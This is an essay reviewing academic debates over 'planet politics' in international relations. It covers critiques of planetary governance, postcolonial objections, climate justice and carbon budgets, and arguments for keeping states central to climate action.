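In the 1990s David Held, Daniele Archibugi and Mary Kaldor argued for "cosmopolitan democracy", in which laws and institutions above the state would protect people whose own governments abused them. Tony Blair used similar language to defend NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999, which the Security Council had not authorised, and supporters of the 2003 invasion of Iraq spoke of freeing Iraqis from a tyrant.

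Chandler and colleagues expect planet politics to repeat this history, in which a universal value justifies overriding sovereignty, powerful governments choose when to do so, and people in weaker countries live with the results. In their view, the manifesto replaces human rights with biodiversity and war crimes with crimes against nature but keeps the same arrangement, and changing "global" to "planetary" does not create a new theory. They especially distrust the proposed council, in which experts and advocates for nature could act with the support of only a minority of states. They compare it to a "coalition of the willing", the American term for the countries that joined the war in Iraq.

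Levine and colleagues deny having a hidden "liberal-imperialist agenda", but the label "cosmopolitan" still fits them. Burke and colleagues asked readers to accept "the cosmopolitan and enmeshed nature of this world", and Burke later called his own theory interspecies cosmopolitanism.

The inference from cosmopolitan to imperialist is weaker. Kaldor believes in law above the state but opposed the invasion of Iraq, so that belief does not commit anyone to supporting the war. The manifesto contains no plan for military action, and the council that Burke and Fishel described in 2016 could not impose sanctions. The danger comes from their 2024 plan with Celermajer, which would let the council refer a defiant government to the Security Council, where the five permanent members could protect themselves and their allies. A government that wanted to invade a poor country to protect its forests could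 cite such a referral as a precedent, even if the council's designers had not intended this.

### Law for the weak

Chandler and colleagues predict that strong states would ignore the new laws while weak ones suffered under them. They object to the treaties that the manifesto takes as its model for banning coal. Those treaties ban chemical and biological weapons, known as the poor man's weapons of mass destruction, which states with nuclear arsenals could renounce without losing much power.

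Chandler and colleagues also ask why the ban should cover coal but not oil or industrial farming. India gets roughly three-quarters of its electricity from coal, while the United States relies far more on gas and Norway's economy depends heavily on oil and gas. A treaty against coal alone would demand much more of India than of these two richer countries. The critics doubt that the ban would work in any case, since governments have banned many drugs, yet the illegal trade in them is still one of the world's largest markets.

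The International Criminal Court's record gives some support to the critics' fear of selective justice. Everyone it tried in its first twenty years was African. It issued an arrest warrant for Vladimir Putin in 2023, but Russia has not handed him over. If the court heard ecocide cases, its prosecutor would find it easier to bring a mining boss in a small country to trial than a minister in a large one.

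Levine and colleagues reply that the manifesto called for resistance as well as governance, and that reforming environmental law is one important line of change among others. The manifesto supports this reading. In it, Burke and colleagues wrote that new international law is not enough by itself, and that planet politics must be a practice "of governance and of subversion". The Planet Politics Institute also describes its purpose as connecting academic research to "real-world struggles for political change". It is therefore unfair to accuse Burke and colleagues of relying on law alone. However, the reply does not address unequal enforcement, because protest does not make a court fairer if the court still spares the powerful.

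But weak states often want more international law. Vanuatu, a Pacific country with about 300,000 people and no army, led the campaign that brought climate change before the International Court of Justice. In July 2025 the court advised that states have legal duties to protect the climate. Its opinion is not binding, but Vanuatu has few other ways to put pressure on a large polluter. The critics have good reason to demand laws that bind strong states, but they have not shown that weak states would do better without international law.

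### The planet as messenger

The fourth charge concerns democracy. Burke and colleagues wrote that people can no longer treat politics as a clash of human preferences and interests, because "the planet is telling us" that freedom has limits. Chandler and colleagues object that this ends debate without answering opponents, since anyone who claims to know what the planet wants can dismiss them as enemies of life on Earth. They call this a "God trick", Haraway's phrase for pretending to see everything from no particular position.

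Chandler and colleagues add that the planet has no wishes. They quote the philosopher Isabelle Stengers, who describes it as indifferent to human reasons and projects. Colebrook argues that people who try to remove humans from the centre of the world often end up imagining the world as one giant person, which she calls "ultrahumanism". Chandler and colleagues conclude that the manifesto amounts to a call to abolish politics.

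Levine and colleagues offer two defences. One is that they practise reflexivity, the habit of examining one's own standpoint and its limits. This answers the accusation of a God trick well. Burke and colleagues had already denied speaking from any "Archimedean height", a point outside the world from which to judge it. They also expected their project to involve conflict, and Burke and Fishel later designed elected assemblies, which suggests that they did not want to abolish politics.

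The other defence is that several cultures' understandings of the cosmos treat the Earth and its changes as communicative, though Chakrabarty denies that the Earth system is. Perhaps Levine and colleagues mean only that people can learn from changes around them, as a forester learns about past droughts from tree rings. In that case people still have to decide for themselves which freedoms to give up. If they mean something stronger, people with different cosmologies will still receive different messages and have to argue about what to do. The charge holds against the manifesto's sentence about the planet but not against the project as a whole.

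The legal scholar Jedediah Purdy shares this fear but reaches a different conclusion. He warns that ideas of nature have served as "an alibi for technocratic governance that short-circuits democracy". Yet he also asks whether humanity could become a political community able to act on the scale of the forces that now shape the planet. He expects it to need sovereign institutions for that, while Chandler and colleagues see those institutions as the problem.

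### Governing nature from inside it

Their distrust of institutions rests partly on posthumanism, a family of theories that reject the separation of humans from nature and the idea that only humans are political agents. Lundborg's *The Anthropocene rupture in international relations* (2022) describes Cudworth and Hobden's version. They regard the world of national and international politics as an "artifice" that cannot capture the reality of life on Earth. They would explain international politics through complex systems in which people, other species and physical processes affect one another.

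The Irish famine of the 1840s would suit their approach. A microbe from the Americas destroyed the potato crop, and British policy made the hunger far worse. More than a million people emigrated, many of them to the United States, where Irish voters later influenced relations with Britain. A historian who began with the British and American governments would miss what started these events.

Chandler and colleagues build a case against planetary government on this view:

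1. Modern policymakers assume that nature lies outside society and obeys fixed laws, so they can predict how a policy will affect it.
2. The present crisis shows that humans are part of nature and that the whole is full of feedback loops and surprises.
3. Nobody stands above nature and can direct it, so policies that try to do so will be ridiculous or will backfire.

The conclusion goes further than the premises allow. People can regulate part of a system from inside it. Engineers who chlorinate a city's water are part of nature and drink the water themselves, but they still prevent cholera. Surprises are a reason to start carefully, watch the results and change course, in a village experiment as much as in a treaty. The argument does raise a problem for the manifesto's claim that human activity and nature are "existentially indistinguishable", because a law has to be addressed to somebody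 and "social nature" cannot be held legally responsible.

Chandler and colleagues have a similar difficulty. Osborne, in *The Planet as Political Subject*, sees a "stark opposition" between social ideas of politics and the "neo-naturalist" ideas in the work of Bruno Latour and Chakrabarty. The critics want to combine the two. Their Capitalocene argument is social because it singles out mill owners and investors as people who could have acted differently, but their posthumanism plays down the difference between those people and everything else that acts on the world. They have to bring some of that difference back in order to blame the owners and not the coal.

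### Latour and the map of sovereign states

Latour gave the keynote address at the 2015 conference where Burke and colleagues first presented the manifesto, and both camps claim him as an ally. Latour (2016), in *Onus orbis terrarum*, traces part of the failure of climate politics to the idea of a bounded body with autonomy over its territory. In an extract in Geographical Imaginations' *‘Empire of the Globe’* (2016), he complains that geopolitics "remains stubbornly Newtonian". Newton's physics placed every object in one uniform space. Political maps show countries the same way, as patches on a grid of longitude and latitude that differ only in location.

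A Dutch dairy farm occupies one such patch. Its cows may eat soya from Brazil, its fertiliser may be made with imported gas, and its methane warms the air over Bangladesh. Dutch law covers the fields but little of the land and air on which the farm depends. Latour thought carbon dioxide's entry into politics was a good occasion to rid sovereignty of what he called its "odd physics".

Chandler and colleagues use this against the manifesto, and they have a point, since an eco-region with a boundary, a constitution and a seat on a council looks much like a state with different borders. But Latour's criticism of borders is compatible with institutions that cross them, and he did not share their objection to giving nature representatives. In May 2015 he helped stage a mock climate conference near Paris, where students spoke for the oceans, forests and soil alongside state delegations.

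Latour did agree with the critics that the hopes of the 1990s were over. In *On a possible triangulation of some present political positions*, a May 2016 lecture in Berlin, he said that globalisation had rested on an unexamined belief that the whole planet would modernise towards a single end point, and that this was no longer happening.

### Dog walkers, dolphins and a deadline

Chandler and colleagues propose a "Non-Manifesto for the Capitalocene" in place of the manifesto. They refuse to support global emergency measures, just as they would a state of emergency at home, and they reject the idea that politics should consist of preserving and repairing ecosystems. They call the Non-Manifesto a heuristic device to make clear that they will not debate policy on the manifesto's terms, and they insist that it is not a call for inaction.

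Chandler and colleagues want action to start from below. They borrow a programme from the geographer Simon Springer, who urges people to express rage at the present economic order, to ignore it where they can, and to practise "prefigurative politics", which means living now in the way they hope everyone will live later. They give examples of people who already live well with other species. Cudworth has studied communities of dog walkers in Britain. In Brazil, fishers work with dolphins that drive fish towards their nets. In Africa, birds called honeyguides lead people to wild bees' nests and eat the wax the people leave. Chandler and colleagues also recommend community economies, in which people organise work and exchange around shared livelihoods instead of profit.

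These examples show, as Chandler and colleagues say, that people can have relations with other species that are not exploitative, but none of them closes a power station. The critics do not explain how such communities would spread, how many it would take to change a country's energy supply, or what would happen to investors who preferred the status quo. The high-risk line for carbon dioxide is only about a decade away, and the Non-Manifesto contains no proposals for acting before then.

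The critics could answer that catastrophe has already arrived, so it is wrong to describe the situation as a race against a deadline. They could also point out that governments have met for three decades without acting in time, as Burke and colleagues admit. This is true, and states have not adopted a coal treaty either. But anyone can check whether a country has stopped burning coal, while it is hard to know what would count as failure for a prefigurative politics.

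Campaigns against coal in the United States are a better example of bottom-up action. From the early 2000s, local groups working with the Sierra Club, an environmental organisation, helped to stop well over a hundred planned coal power stations. They organised protests, challenged permits at public hearings and went to court. Their success supports the critics' faith in action from below, but it also supports Levine and colleagues, because the campaigners needed regulators and judges with the power to block the plants.

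### The climate Leviathan

Two geographers, Joel Wainwright and Geoff Mann, develop the fear of a planetary ruler in much more detail in *Climate Leviathan* (2018). The title comes from Thomas Hobbes, who argued in 1651 that people should submit to a single sovereign for their safety. The book also uses the German jurist Carl Schmitt's definition of the sovereign as whoever decides when an emergency suspends the normal rules. Green European Journal's *Sovereignty on a Changing Planet* explains that Wainwright and Mann sort possible futures by whether capitalism survives and whether a planetary sovereign emerges. Such a sovereign could declare a climate emergency and decide who may emit carbon.

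| | Capitalism survives | Capitalism ends |
|---|---|---|
| A planetary sovereign emerges | Climate Leviathan | Climate Mao |
| No planetary sovereign emerges | Climate Behemoth | Climate X |

In Hyvönen's summary of the argument in *The Plural Planet* (2024), Leviathan is the most likely outcome as capitalist societies adapt to a worsening climate. It would take command in the name of protecting life while keeping the capitalist economy going. Wainwright and Mann hope instead for Climate X, which would do without both capital and a world ruler, a name that reflects how little they can say about it. The introduction to *How Governments React to Climate Change*, an interview with Wainwright and Mann (2021), gives their view that a more forceful international order is emerging but is unlikely to prevent catastrophic warming; people could therefore lose their freedom and still not get a safe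 climate.

The manifesto does not fit neatly into the table. Burke and colleagues want planetary authority and blame capitalism, which would put them closer to Climate Mao than to Leviathan. Their council also lacks the power to suspend normal rules or enforce its decisions, so it would not be sovereign in Schmitt's sense. This defence is weak because, if large emitters ignored the council, its supporters would have to accept failure or give it real power over governments, in which case the fear of a Leviathan would apply to it.

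Events have so far given little support to the prediction. The United States left the Paris Agreement for a second time in January 2026, which looks more like Behemoth, the future in which capitalist states reject planetary authority. Stephanie Wakefield found a conceptual weakness in an early version of the argument. In a comment published with Antipode's *Symposium on Joel Wainwright and Geoff Mann's 'Climate Leviathan'*, Wakefield objected that it treated security and sovereignty as if they were the same thing. Insurers, city planners and engineers can make people safer from floods without anyone ruling the planet. (Wakefield later wrote on the limits of posthumanism with Chandler himself, in *The Asymmetrical Anthropocene* (Wakefield, Chandler and Grove, 2021).)

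The broader fear of authoritarian climate policy has some basis, though. The political theorist Ross Mittiga argued in 2021 that authoritarian measures could be legitimate if nothing else would protect people from climate change. *A Reply to Our Critics* (2025), a *Journal of Democracy* essay responding to Mittiga and others, rejects the suggestion that eco-authoritarianism is a straw man.

Hyvönen draws on Hannah Arendt to look for a way of protecting life without a planetary sovereign. Arendt thought that politics depends on plurality, the fact that many different people share the Earth, rather than on a single sovereign will. She also admired the Roman idea of law as a lasting relationship between parties who had been in conflict, such as Rome's aristocrats and common people. Hyvönen would extend such relationships to other species, with scientists and Indigenous peoples helping citizens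 to see what is at stake. This avoids a ruler, but Rome's aristocrats came to terms because the common people could refuse to fight for the city. A coral reef cannot put comparable pressure on a government, so its human allies would have to find a way to do so.

### A future that keeps moving away

Lundborg thinks that Burke and colleagues make the same mistake as their posthuman critics. In their manifesto, Burke and colleagues imagine a future in which humans have stopped putting themselves at the centre of the world, and they ask people to work towards it. But people have to imagine that future and bring it about, which puts them back at the centre. Chandler, Latour, Cudworth and Hobden seem to avoid the problem by saying that humans are already entangled with everything else and need only adjust. Lundborg replies that complete adjustment is just another ideal, and that neither group can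 reach the ideal it pursues.

The alternative comes from the French philosopher Jacques Derrida, who distinguished the future that people can plan from *l'avenir*, the arrival of something they could not have foreseen. Lundborg wants scholars to think of the international order as having a life, meaning it changes and can die. Heatwaves, floods and storms expose what a system built for the survival of states cannot do. They may also create openings for political struggles that nobody planned. Lundborg denies that this means waiting, because people always have to decide without complete knowledge.

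The comparison is useful for showing how much the two sides in *Millennium* have in common, but it does not show that their goals are pointless. An ideal that nobody can fully reach may still help people choose between the options they have. In 1997 Sweden's parliament set the aim of eliminating road deaths and serious injuries. Sweden has never achieved it, but annual road deaths have fallen by more than half because engineers used the aim to redesign junctions and put barriers between lanes. Lundborg prefers to respond to the Anthropocene with a "trembling" at the loss of control, but concedes that this does not translate into any specific line of action.

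## Postcolonial and Indigenous objections to a single humanity

Burke and colleagues open the manifesto by saying that ecological collapse gives new urgency to the claim that "we are all in this together". Postcolonial and Indigenous scholars object to that "we". They argue that humanity neither caused the crisis nor faces it as a single group, and that for many colonised peoples a world has already ended. Like Chandler, Cudworth and Hobden, they worry that planetary institutions will serve the powerful, but they put more weight on conquest and slavery, which determined who became powerful.

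### Who emitted the carbon

The Global Carbon Project's estimates for 2024 and historical totals from Carbon Brief, a climate news site, support the claim about causes.

| | Share of world population | Share of fossil carbon dioxide, 2024 | Tonnes per person, 2024 | Share of all carbon dioxide, 1850–2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4% | 13% | 14 | 20% |
| China | 17% | 32% | 9 | 11% |
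| Russia | 2% | 5% | 12 | 7% |
| India | 18% | 8% | 2 | 3% |

The historical column includes carbon from cleared forests. In 2023 Carbon Brief recalculated the figures by attributing emissions from territories under colonial rule to the powers that ruled them. Britain's share rose from about 3 per cent to about 5 per cent, partly because of forests cleared in India and Burma.

People's emissions differ even more by income than by nationality. The economist Lucas Chancel estimated that the richest tenth of the world's people caused 48 per cent of emissions in 2019 and the poorest half caused 12 per cent. Nearly two-thirds of the inequality in emissions was between people in the same country, compared with just over a third in 1990. A factory owner in Shanghai or Mumbai may therefore have more in common with one in Chicago than with a farm labourer nearby. China's total emissions since 1850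 have also passed those of the European Union's members, although China's are about a third as large per inhabitant.

The harm is also unequal. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change found that between 2010 and 2020, the death rate from floods, droughts and storms was 15 times as high in highly vulnerable regions as in the least vulnerable ones.

These figures refute the idea that humanity in general is to blame, but they don't support a simple division between a guilty North and an innocent South. They also don't weaken the physical part of the manifesto's argument, since a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whoever emits it.

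### Worlds that have already ended

In 1838 a militia marched more than 800 Potawatomi people from Indiana to what is now Kansas. About forty died on the way, most of them children, and the survivors had to adapt to unfamiliar plants, animals and weather. Kyle Whyte, a Potawatomi philosopher, compares climate change to "colonial déjà vu" because it threatens to displace Indigenous peoples again. *The End of the World, for Whom?*, a first-person essay, similarly describes climate activists who grew up in "shattered post-apocalyptic worlds".

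Four years after the manifesto appeared, Audra Mitchell, one of its five authors, took up this argument in *Worlding beyond ‘the’ ‘end’ of ‘the world’* (Mitchell and Chaudhury, 2020). Mitchell and Chaudhury examine popular books and academic work on human extinction, global catastrophic risks and ecological collapse, and ask whose world these writers expect to end. They argue that the writers claim to protect humanity but are really trying to secure "white futures", in which the societies that now dominate the world survive and recover. They find more just alternatives in Black, Indigenous and South Asian futurism, where people whom such books tend to treat as victims imagine their own futures.

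The criticism applies to the manifesto, which announced an end and claimed to speak for everyone threatened by it. Burke and colleagues called for ideas from "indigenous and marginalised cosmologies", but gave these ideas a secondary role in a plan for saving the world as a whole.

In a 2008 book on global catastrophic risks, the economist Robin Hanson suggested stocking an underground refuge with "real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers", who would know how to live if civilisation collapsed. They would need to be "disciplined enough to wait peacefully" until it was safe to leave. Mitchell and Chaudhury wrote that Hanson "quite literally" proposed imprisoning and enslaving people of colour so that whiteness could regenerate. Hanson replied that he meant to hire such people with their consent, and that repopulating the world with people of colour would be an odd way to promote whiteness.

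Hanson is right about the passage, which mentions neither force nor race. A milder criticism would be fair, because he values foragers for skills that could help humanity industrialize again and does not consider that they might prefer to stay foragers.

The exchange also exposes a weakness in the article's method of inferring motives from what writers leave out. An astronomer may omit colonial history because they know nothing about it, with no wish to preserve white rule. It would be better to ask whom a policy protects. A telescope that finds dangerous asteroids protects Lagos as much as London, but a refuge protects only the people its builders let in.

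Davidson (2024), in *The Apocalypse from Below*, accepts that warnings about the end of the world often present the fears of prosperous people as everyone's. Davidson still defends such warnings when they come from the oppressed, because they can make an unjust situation clearer and reveal new possibilities. On this view, a speech by Tuvalu's prime minister about rising seas is easier to defend than a Pentagon scenario about refugees. This distinction is useful for judging the politics of a warning, but not whether the warning is true. "Planet Politics", written by five academics at universities in Australia, the United States and Canada, also fits awkwardly into a division between the powerful and the oppressed.

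### Latour and the people he left out

Burke and colleagues first presented the manifesto at a conference on "Failure and Denial in World Politics", where Latour also spoke. IR scholars had barely known Latour's work a few years earlier, according to a blog post announcing the *2015 Millennium Conference* (2015). Anna Agathangelou applied the conference theme to Latour's work in "Bruno Latour and Ecology Politics", which *Millennium* published in the same issue as the manifesto. Latour wanted politics to bring humans and nonhumans together in a common world. Agathangelou objected that colonialism and slavery had already determined which people counted as human, and that an ecological politics that ignores this history is itself a form of denial.

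Caribbean planters listed enslaved people in their inventories beside cattle and mills. A theorist who welcomes blurring the line between people and things has to account for this history.

The Métis anthropologist Zoe Todd makes a related complaint about credit. Todd recalls waiting at Latour's 2013 lecture in Edinburgh for him to mention Indigenous thinkers who had long understood the climate as bound up with human conduct, but he did not. Chipato and Chandler (2023), in *After the end of the world?*, add that Latour treats the crisis of modern thought mainly as a problem for Europe.

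Todd's complaint is fair, and scholars could act on it immediately by citing different people. But it does not make Indigenous knowledge and Earth system science the same. Chakrabarty ties the idea of the Earth system to that one science, but denies that this dishonours other traditions.

### Simangan's three anxieties

Dahlia Simangan, a member of the Planet Politics Institute, is a friendlier critic of planet politics. In *How should IR deal with the “end of the world”?*, Simangan borrows three kinds of anxiety from the theologian Paul Tillich and finds a bad habit of thought behind the usual response to each.

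- **Survival.** People fear human extinction. They turn a vague dread into a definite threat that governments can fight, and so put human survival ahead of everything else that could be lost.
- **The meaning of the human.** The Anthropocene unsettles people's sense of who they are. Many writers respond by speaking of a single humanity, which spreads the blame evenly and hides colonial history.
- **Stewardship.** People feel guilty about the damage and want to put it right. Some then appoint themselves managers of the planet, with more confidence than their record deserves.

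Simangan's best evidence concerns stewardship. She cites Frank Biermann and Ina Möller, who found that poor countries were underrepresented in international discussions of climate engineering and called the results "rich man's solutions". If a few governments sprayed particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, they could change rainfall over farms whose owners had no say in the decision.

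Simangan also responds to the manifesto's remark that "we need not focus on who is responsible". She agrees that people must adapt, but adds that those least able to do so are in that condition because of those most responsible. Asking who is to blame is therefore of practical use, because it helps to decide who should pay for adaptation, such as building a sea wall.

Her advice on extinction is less convincing. She wants IR scholars to stop trying to make the future certain and to welcome "other worlds" that may follow this one. She hopes these will be less racist and oppressive, but nothing about extinction makes that likely. People whose island may disappear also have good reason to care more about keeping the present world than about being open to the next.

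In two earlier articles, Simangan asked why Asia and the Pacific appeared so rarely in IR scholarship on the Anthropocene. She argued that Western ideas dominate the discussion and marginalise formerly colonised societies, many of which are highly exposed to environmental danger.

Scholarship that treats humanity as a single actor can miss differences in responsibility and power, as the case of Enewetak atoll shows. Geologists proposed fallout from hydrogen bombs as the marker of a human epoch. The United States exploded the first of these bombs at Enewetak in November 1952, destroying an entire island, after American forces had moved the atoll's people elsewhere. One government produced that fallout, on land belonging to people who had no power to refuse, although a textbook might attribute it to humanity as a whole.

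The region casts as much doubt on the idea of a single "global South" as on the idea of a single humanity. It includes China, the largest emitter of greenhouse gases, and Japan, a former imperial power that ruled Enewetak before the United States did.

### Hope that leaves the present alone

Several of these critics look to colonised peoples for a better future. Chipato and Chandler warn that this can become a way of avoiding the present. They describe scholars who find alternative worlds in the creativity and resilience of people who survived slavery and conquest. Those scholars place the catastrophe in the past and treat survival as a lesson for everyone else. Chipato and Chandler argue that the violence is ongoing, and that praising people for adapting to it may help it continue.

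The Maroons of Jamaica, who escaped slavery and built free communities in the mountains, illustrate the problem. Their communities were in some ways an alternative world, but they existed within a slave society. Their freedom came to depend on helping to preserve that society, because the peace they made with the British in 1739 required them, among other things, to return people who ran away from the plantations.

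Chipato and Chandler call their position the "Black Horizon". They regard hostility to Black people as part of the foundation of the modern world, so they argue that this world must be ended before anyone designs another. They compare their approach to that of Marx, who wanted to abolish the conditions that produced working-class life rather than romanticise that life.

The warning is sound, and it counts against Chandler's own earlier work. In 2018, he and his co-authors recommended honeyguides, fishing with dolphins and community economies as signs that people could already live differently. He and Chipato now distrust hopeful alternatives of this kind.

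But Chipato and Chandler never say what ending the modern world would involve, or how anyone would know that it had ended. Enslaved people who rebelled and campaigners who petitioned helped end slavery in the British Empire, and both had some idea of the freedom they wanted rather than refusing to imagine what came next. Even so, the law that followed paid compensation to the owners and nothing to the enslaved.

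### India's claim to carbon space

India's demand for "equitable carbon space" is the hardest case for planet politics because it is a former colony's appeal to justice, which the manifesto rejected for the sake of the planet.

Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain of the Centre for Science and Environment in Delhi argued in 1991 that everyone has an equal claim to the atmosphere's limited capacity to absorb carbon without dangerous warming, and that rich countries had taken far more than their share. Agarwal and Narain distinguished the "survival emissions" of the poor from the "luxury emissions" of the rich, and called treating the two alike environmental colonialism.

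Burke and colleagues objected that nobody can divide the air along national borders, and that carbon dioxide had already passed the safe level. The first objection doesn't rule out sharing emissions, because governments could do that without dividing the air, just as Norway and Russia share out the catch of Arctic cod every year without dividing the sea or the fish.

The point about safety is stronger, but how strong depends on which limit is used. Under a limit of 350 parts per million, there are no emissions left to share. The Global Carbon Project instead used the temperature goals of the Paris Agreement. It estimated at the end of 2025 that the world could emit about 1,055 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2026 onwards and still have an even chance of staying below 2°C. Divided equally, that is about 130 tonnes per person. An average American would use this up in about nine years,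 and an average Indian in almost sixty. For 1.5°C, the equal share is about 21 tonnes, which would last the American eighteen months and the Indian more than nine years.

If the atmospheric space for emissions really has gone, the claim of justice becomes a claim for compensation. In 2023 Andrew Fanning and Jason Hickel calculated what countries would owe for exceeding an equal share of the 1.5°C carbon budget since 1960. Even if every country reached zero emissions by 2050, countries that had used less than their share would together be owed $192 trillion. No government is likely to pay such a sum. But the calculation shows that a physical limit does not cancel a debt, since a person who eats the last of the shared food still owes something to those who went without.

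None of this makes more Indian coal a good idea. Greenpeace India complained in 2007 that the country's rich were "hiding behind the poor", whose tiny emissions keep the national average low. Extra warming would also badly hurt Indian farmers and neighbouring Bangladesh. Poor households need light and cooling, and a right to emit carbon is valuable to them only as a way to get these. Solar power can now supply much of that electricity, but it requires a large upfront investment, and borrowing costs more in India than in Europe. India therefore has a better claim to cheap finance and technology than to the remaining carbon budget. The manifesto would have been more persuasive if it had combined its refusal with an offer of such finance and technology.

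### One atmosphere and unequal blame

Chakrabarty tries to accommodate both sides of this dispute. In a 2009 essay, republished by Eurozine as *The climate of history*, he described certain physical conditions as "boundary parameters of human existence", which people cannot safely disrupt, whatever freedoms they want to celebrate. His critics have been angered most by the essay's claim that "there are no lifeboats here for the rich and the privileged". Andreas Malm and Alf Hornborg replied in 2014 that Hurricane Katrina had affected the black and white neighbourhoods of New Orleans very differently, and that the rich will have lifeboats for as long as there are human societies.

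Malm and Hornborg are right about any disaster that people are likely to see this century. Chakrabarty's sentence might hold in an extreme case, if warming destroyed the farming on which the rich also depend. His more careful position, that the history of empire and capitalism is necessary but not sufficient for understanding the crisis, does not depend on that sentence. Empire explains much about who burned the coal and who suffers for it, but the same emissions from an equal world would have the same effect on the climate.

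Solving either warming or injustice would not necessarily solve the other, which is uncomfortable for both camps. If everyone had emitted as much as the average American, emissions would have been shared equally, but the planet would be much hotter. The injustice would remain if rich countries stopped emitting tomorrow but kept their wealth, even though warming would slow.

Chakrabarty, who grew up in India, also resists the idea that modernisation was only something Europe did to others. He cites B. R. Ambedkar, who led the Dalits, the people at the bottom of the caste system. Ambedkar thought a democratic society should demand "machinery, and more machinery", because machines could free people from degrading work. Chakrabarty agrees that we can learn much from Indigenous peoples, but asks whether their ways of managing land could feed eight or ten billion people. He finds it chilling that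 the philosopher Déborah Danowski and the anthropologist Eduardo Viveiros de Castro, both admirers of Indigenous thought, expect small populations and simple technologies to become an advantage in "a permanently diminished human world". For that world to come about, many people would have to disappear, and many of them are descendants of those Ambedkar wanted machines to free.

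## The case for keeping states at the centre

When India claimed its share of the atmosphere, a government made the claim on behalf of its people. The same government would have to build the solar parks and power lines if rich countries ever paid for them. Some scholars accept the ecological danger but still put states first, for reasons like this one. "States matter most" can mean three different things, however, and people often argue for one of them as if it proved the others:

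- the actions and rivalries of states best explain what is happening to the planet;
- states are the best available means of limiting the damage;
- people owe their first loyalty to their own state or nation.

Britain closed its last coal power station in September 2024. A historian could attribute the closure mainly to cheap gas and campaigners, agree that only a government could have imposed the carbon tax that helped end coal power, and feel no special loyalty to Britain.

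### Taxes, bans and police

Anatol Lieven, a British writer on war and foreign policy, defends states as a means of acting on climate change in *Climate Change and the Nation State* (2020) and, more briefly, in Prospect's *Why global warming needs national solutions* (2020). Treaties and protest movements cannot themselves replace a power station. They work by getting governments to act, because only governments can carry out or break a treaty. Lieven would change the environmentalists' slogan to "Think globally, act nationally".

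The essay appeared just after the pandemic began, and events seemed to prove him right. Governments closed borders, shut businesses and paid people to stay at home, none of which the World Health Organization could have done. But acting nationally also did harm, since rich countries later reserved far more vaccine than they needed while poor ones waited.

Lieven thinks governments have the necessary power but misjudge what threatens them. American strategists worry about sandbanks that China has fortified in the South China Sea, although the sea will probably cover them within a century. The European heatwave of 2003 killed about 35,000 people by his count, more than France lost in eight years of war in Algeria.

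*Climate nationalism* (2024), a paper from the University of Cambridge, reaches a similar but more qualified conclusion: countries acting in their own interest will cut emissions less efficiently than they would together, but this is the most viable course. A government that subsidises solar panels made at home may get fewer panels for its money than if it bought them abroad, but it is more likely to win the votes for the subsidy.

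Planet politics has little answer to this argument in the near term, since its own plans rely on governments and their police. But states can have the power to act without wanting to use it, and Lieven admits that most have failed so far. He therefore needs to identify what would motivate them to act.

### Nationalism as a motive

Lieven proposes nationalism as the motive, because it links the living with people not yet born. He contrasts it with the way some economists discount the future. At a rate of 6 per cent a year, a £100 benefit is valued today at about £5.40 if it arrives in fifty years, and about 30 pence if it arrives in a hundred. In his view, nationalists cannot reason like this, because a nation expected to last only one generation is a contradiction in terms.

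Lieven adds that strong national communities created every successful welfare state, often during a war or while preparing for one. He dismisses large money transfers between countries as a fantasy, and points to how little help Greece received from its partners in the eurozone crisis. He also hopes that American conservatives who distrust climate scientists will listen to generals. In *Painting Nationalism Green*, Seaton contrasts him with a space tourism enthusiast who thought that people who saw "one big world" from space would help make it a better place.

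National feeling gives people a better reason to build dykes than to close power stations, because a dyke protects the country that builds it, while closing a power station helps every country a little. A patriotic Norwegian who gives up a car does almost nothing for Norway, because the country's share of emissions is so small. The nationalist argument for cutting emissions works better in China and the United States, which emit so much that their cuts would noticeably affect their own future. Lieven's examples tend to involve dykes. For instance, he expects the Army Corps of Engineers, which builds flood defences, to become the most important branch of the American armed forces.

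Lieven's comparison with war has a similar weakness, because a war has an enemy and climate change does not. He also cites the French protests against President Macron's fuel tax as a case of people refusing to make sacrifices. But the protesters waved the national flag and sang the Marseillaise, so they did not lack national feeling. Many of them thought it unfair to tax people who had to drive to work when Macron had just cut taxes on the rich.

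Lieven's answer is progressive taxes and a Green New Deal, a programme of clean industry, jobs and welfare. Tooze (2020), in *Politics for the end of the world*, notes that Lieven shares with its supporters a belief in rebuilding politics and society as a whole. But the more the plan relies on fairness to win people over, the less it needs nationalism.

Stefanie Fishel, who co-wrote the manifesto, replied to Lieven in 2021. Her work with Burke is far from Lieven's position because it treats the state as one of the causes of the crisis. If she and Burke are right, strengthening people's attachment to the nation-state would make the crisis harder to end. Lieven's argument is also about future generations of humans in a particular nation, so it justifies protecting a reef only if that nation needs it.

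Replying to critics in *Response from Anatol Lieven*, Lieven (2021) calls nationalism "a potentially useful tool", not the only one, and denies that it is a doctrine. This makes his position easier to defend, but it also means he shows only that many people already put their nation first and that a government could make use of this, not that people ought to do so. Whether governments can use nationalism without its usual side effects remains in dispute. He favours a civic version based on equal citizenship, but criticises the French Greens for wanting to welcome people displaced by warming.

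Nathan Gardels, who is on the planetary side of the debate, co-founded the Berggruen Institute, where Blake and Gilman work. In *Green Nationalism*, he reports Gilman's call for a world order that goes beyond the nation-state. He accepts that the present political mood is at odds with this goal, but thinks the mood "may still present a path forward".

### The green state

Robyn Eckersley hopes that states can become more than a tool for national survival. In *The green state* (2004), she calls states the gatekeepers of the global order, so greening them is a step towards greening international law. A table published by the British International Studies Association summarises her position as saying that a green state requires a new form of democracy that includes non-human animals and future generations. Burke and Fishel want much the same from their regional assemblies, but Eckersley would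 start with existing states.

Eckersley (2020) argues in *Greening states and societies* that no other institution can do as much to reduce the flow of materials through an economy, or to support the people who lose out as a result. When a country closes its coal mines, for example, somebody has to pay older miners' pensions and retrain younger miners. ISRF's *States of transition* grants that critics can point to plenty of "ecocidal and oppressive behaviour" by states, but adds that states also make markets and build much of the infrastructure.

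The political scientist Daniel Hausknost objects that states face a "glass ceiling". Eckersley sets out his argument at length:

1. A democratic welfare state has five tasks that it cannot give up: keeping order, defending itself, raising revenue, promoting private investment and profit, and keeping the consent of its citizens.
2. Protecting the environment is not one of them. Governments do it because citizens ask for it.
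3. No task may seriously undermine another, so a government can clean up a river but cannot shrink the economy that it taxes.
4. Even a Green Party with a large majority would face the same limits.

Hausknost thinks the ceiling will break once the damage reaches most citizens' daily lives, when it will probably be too late to prevent the worst.

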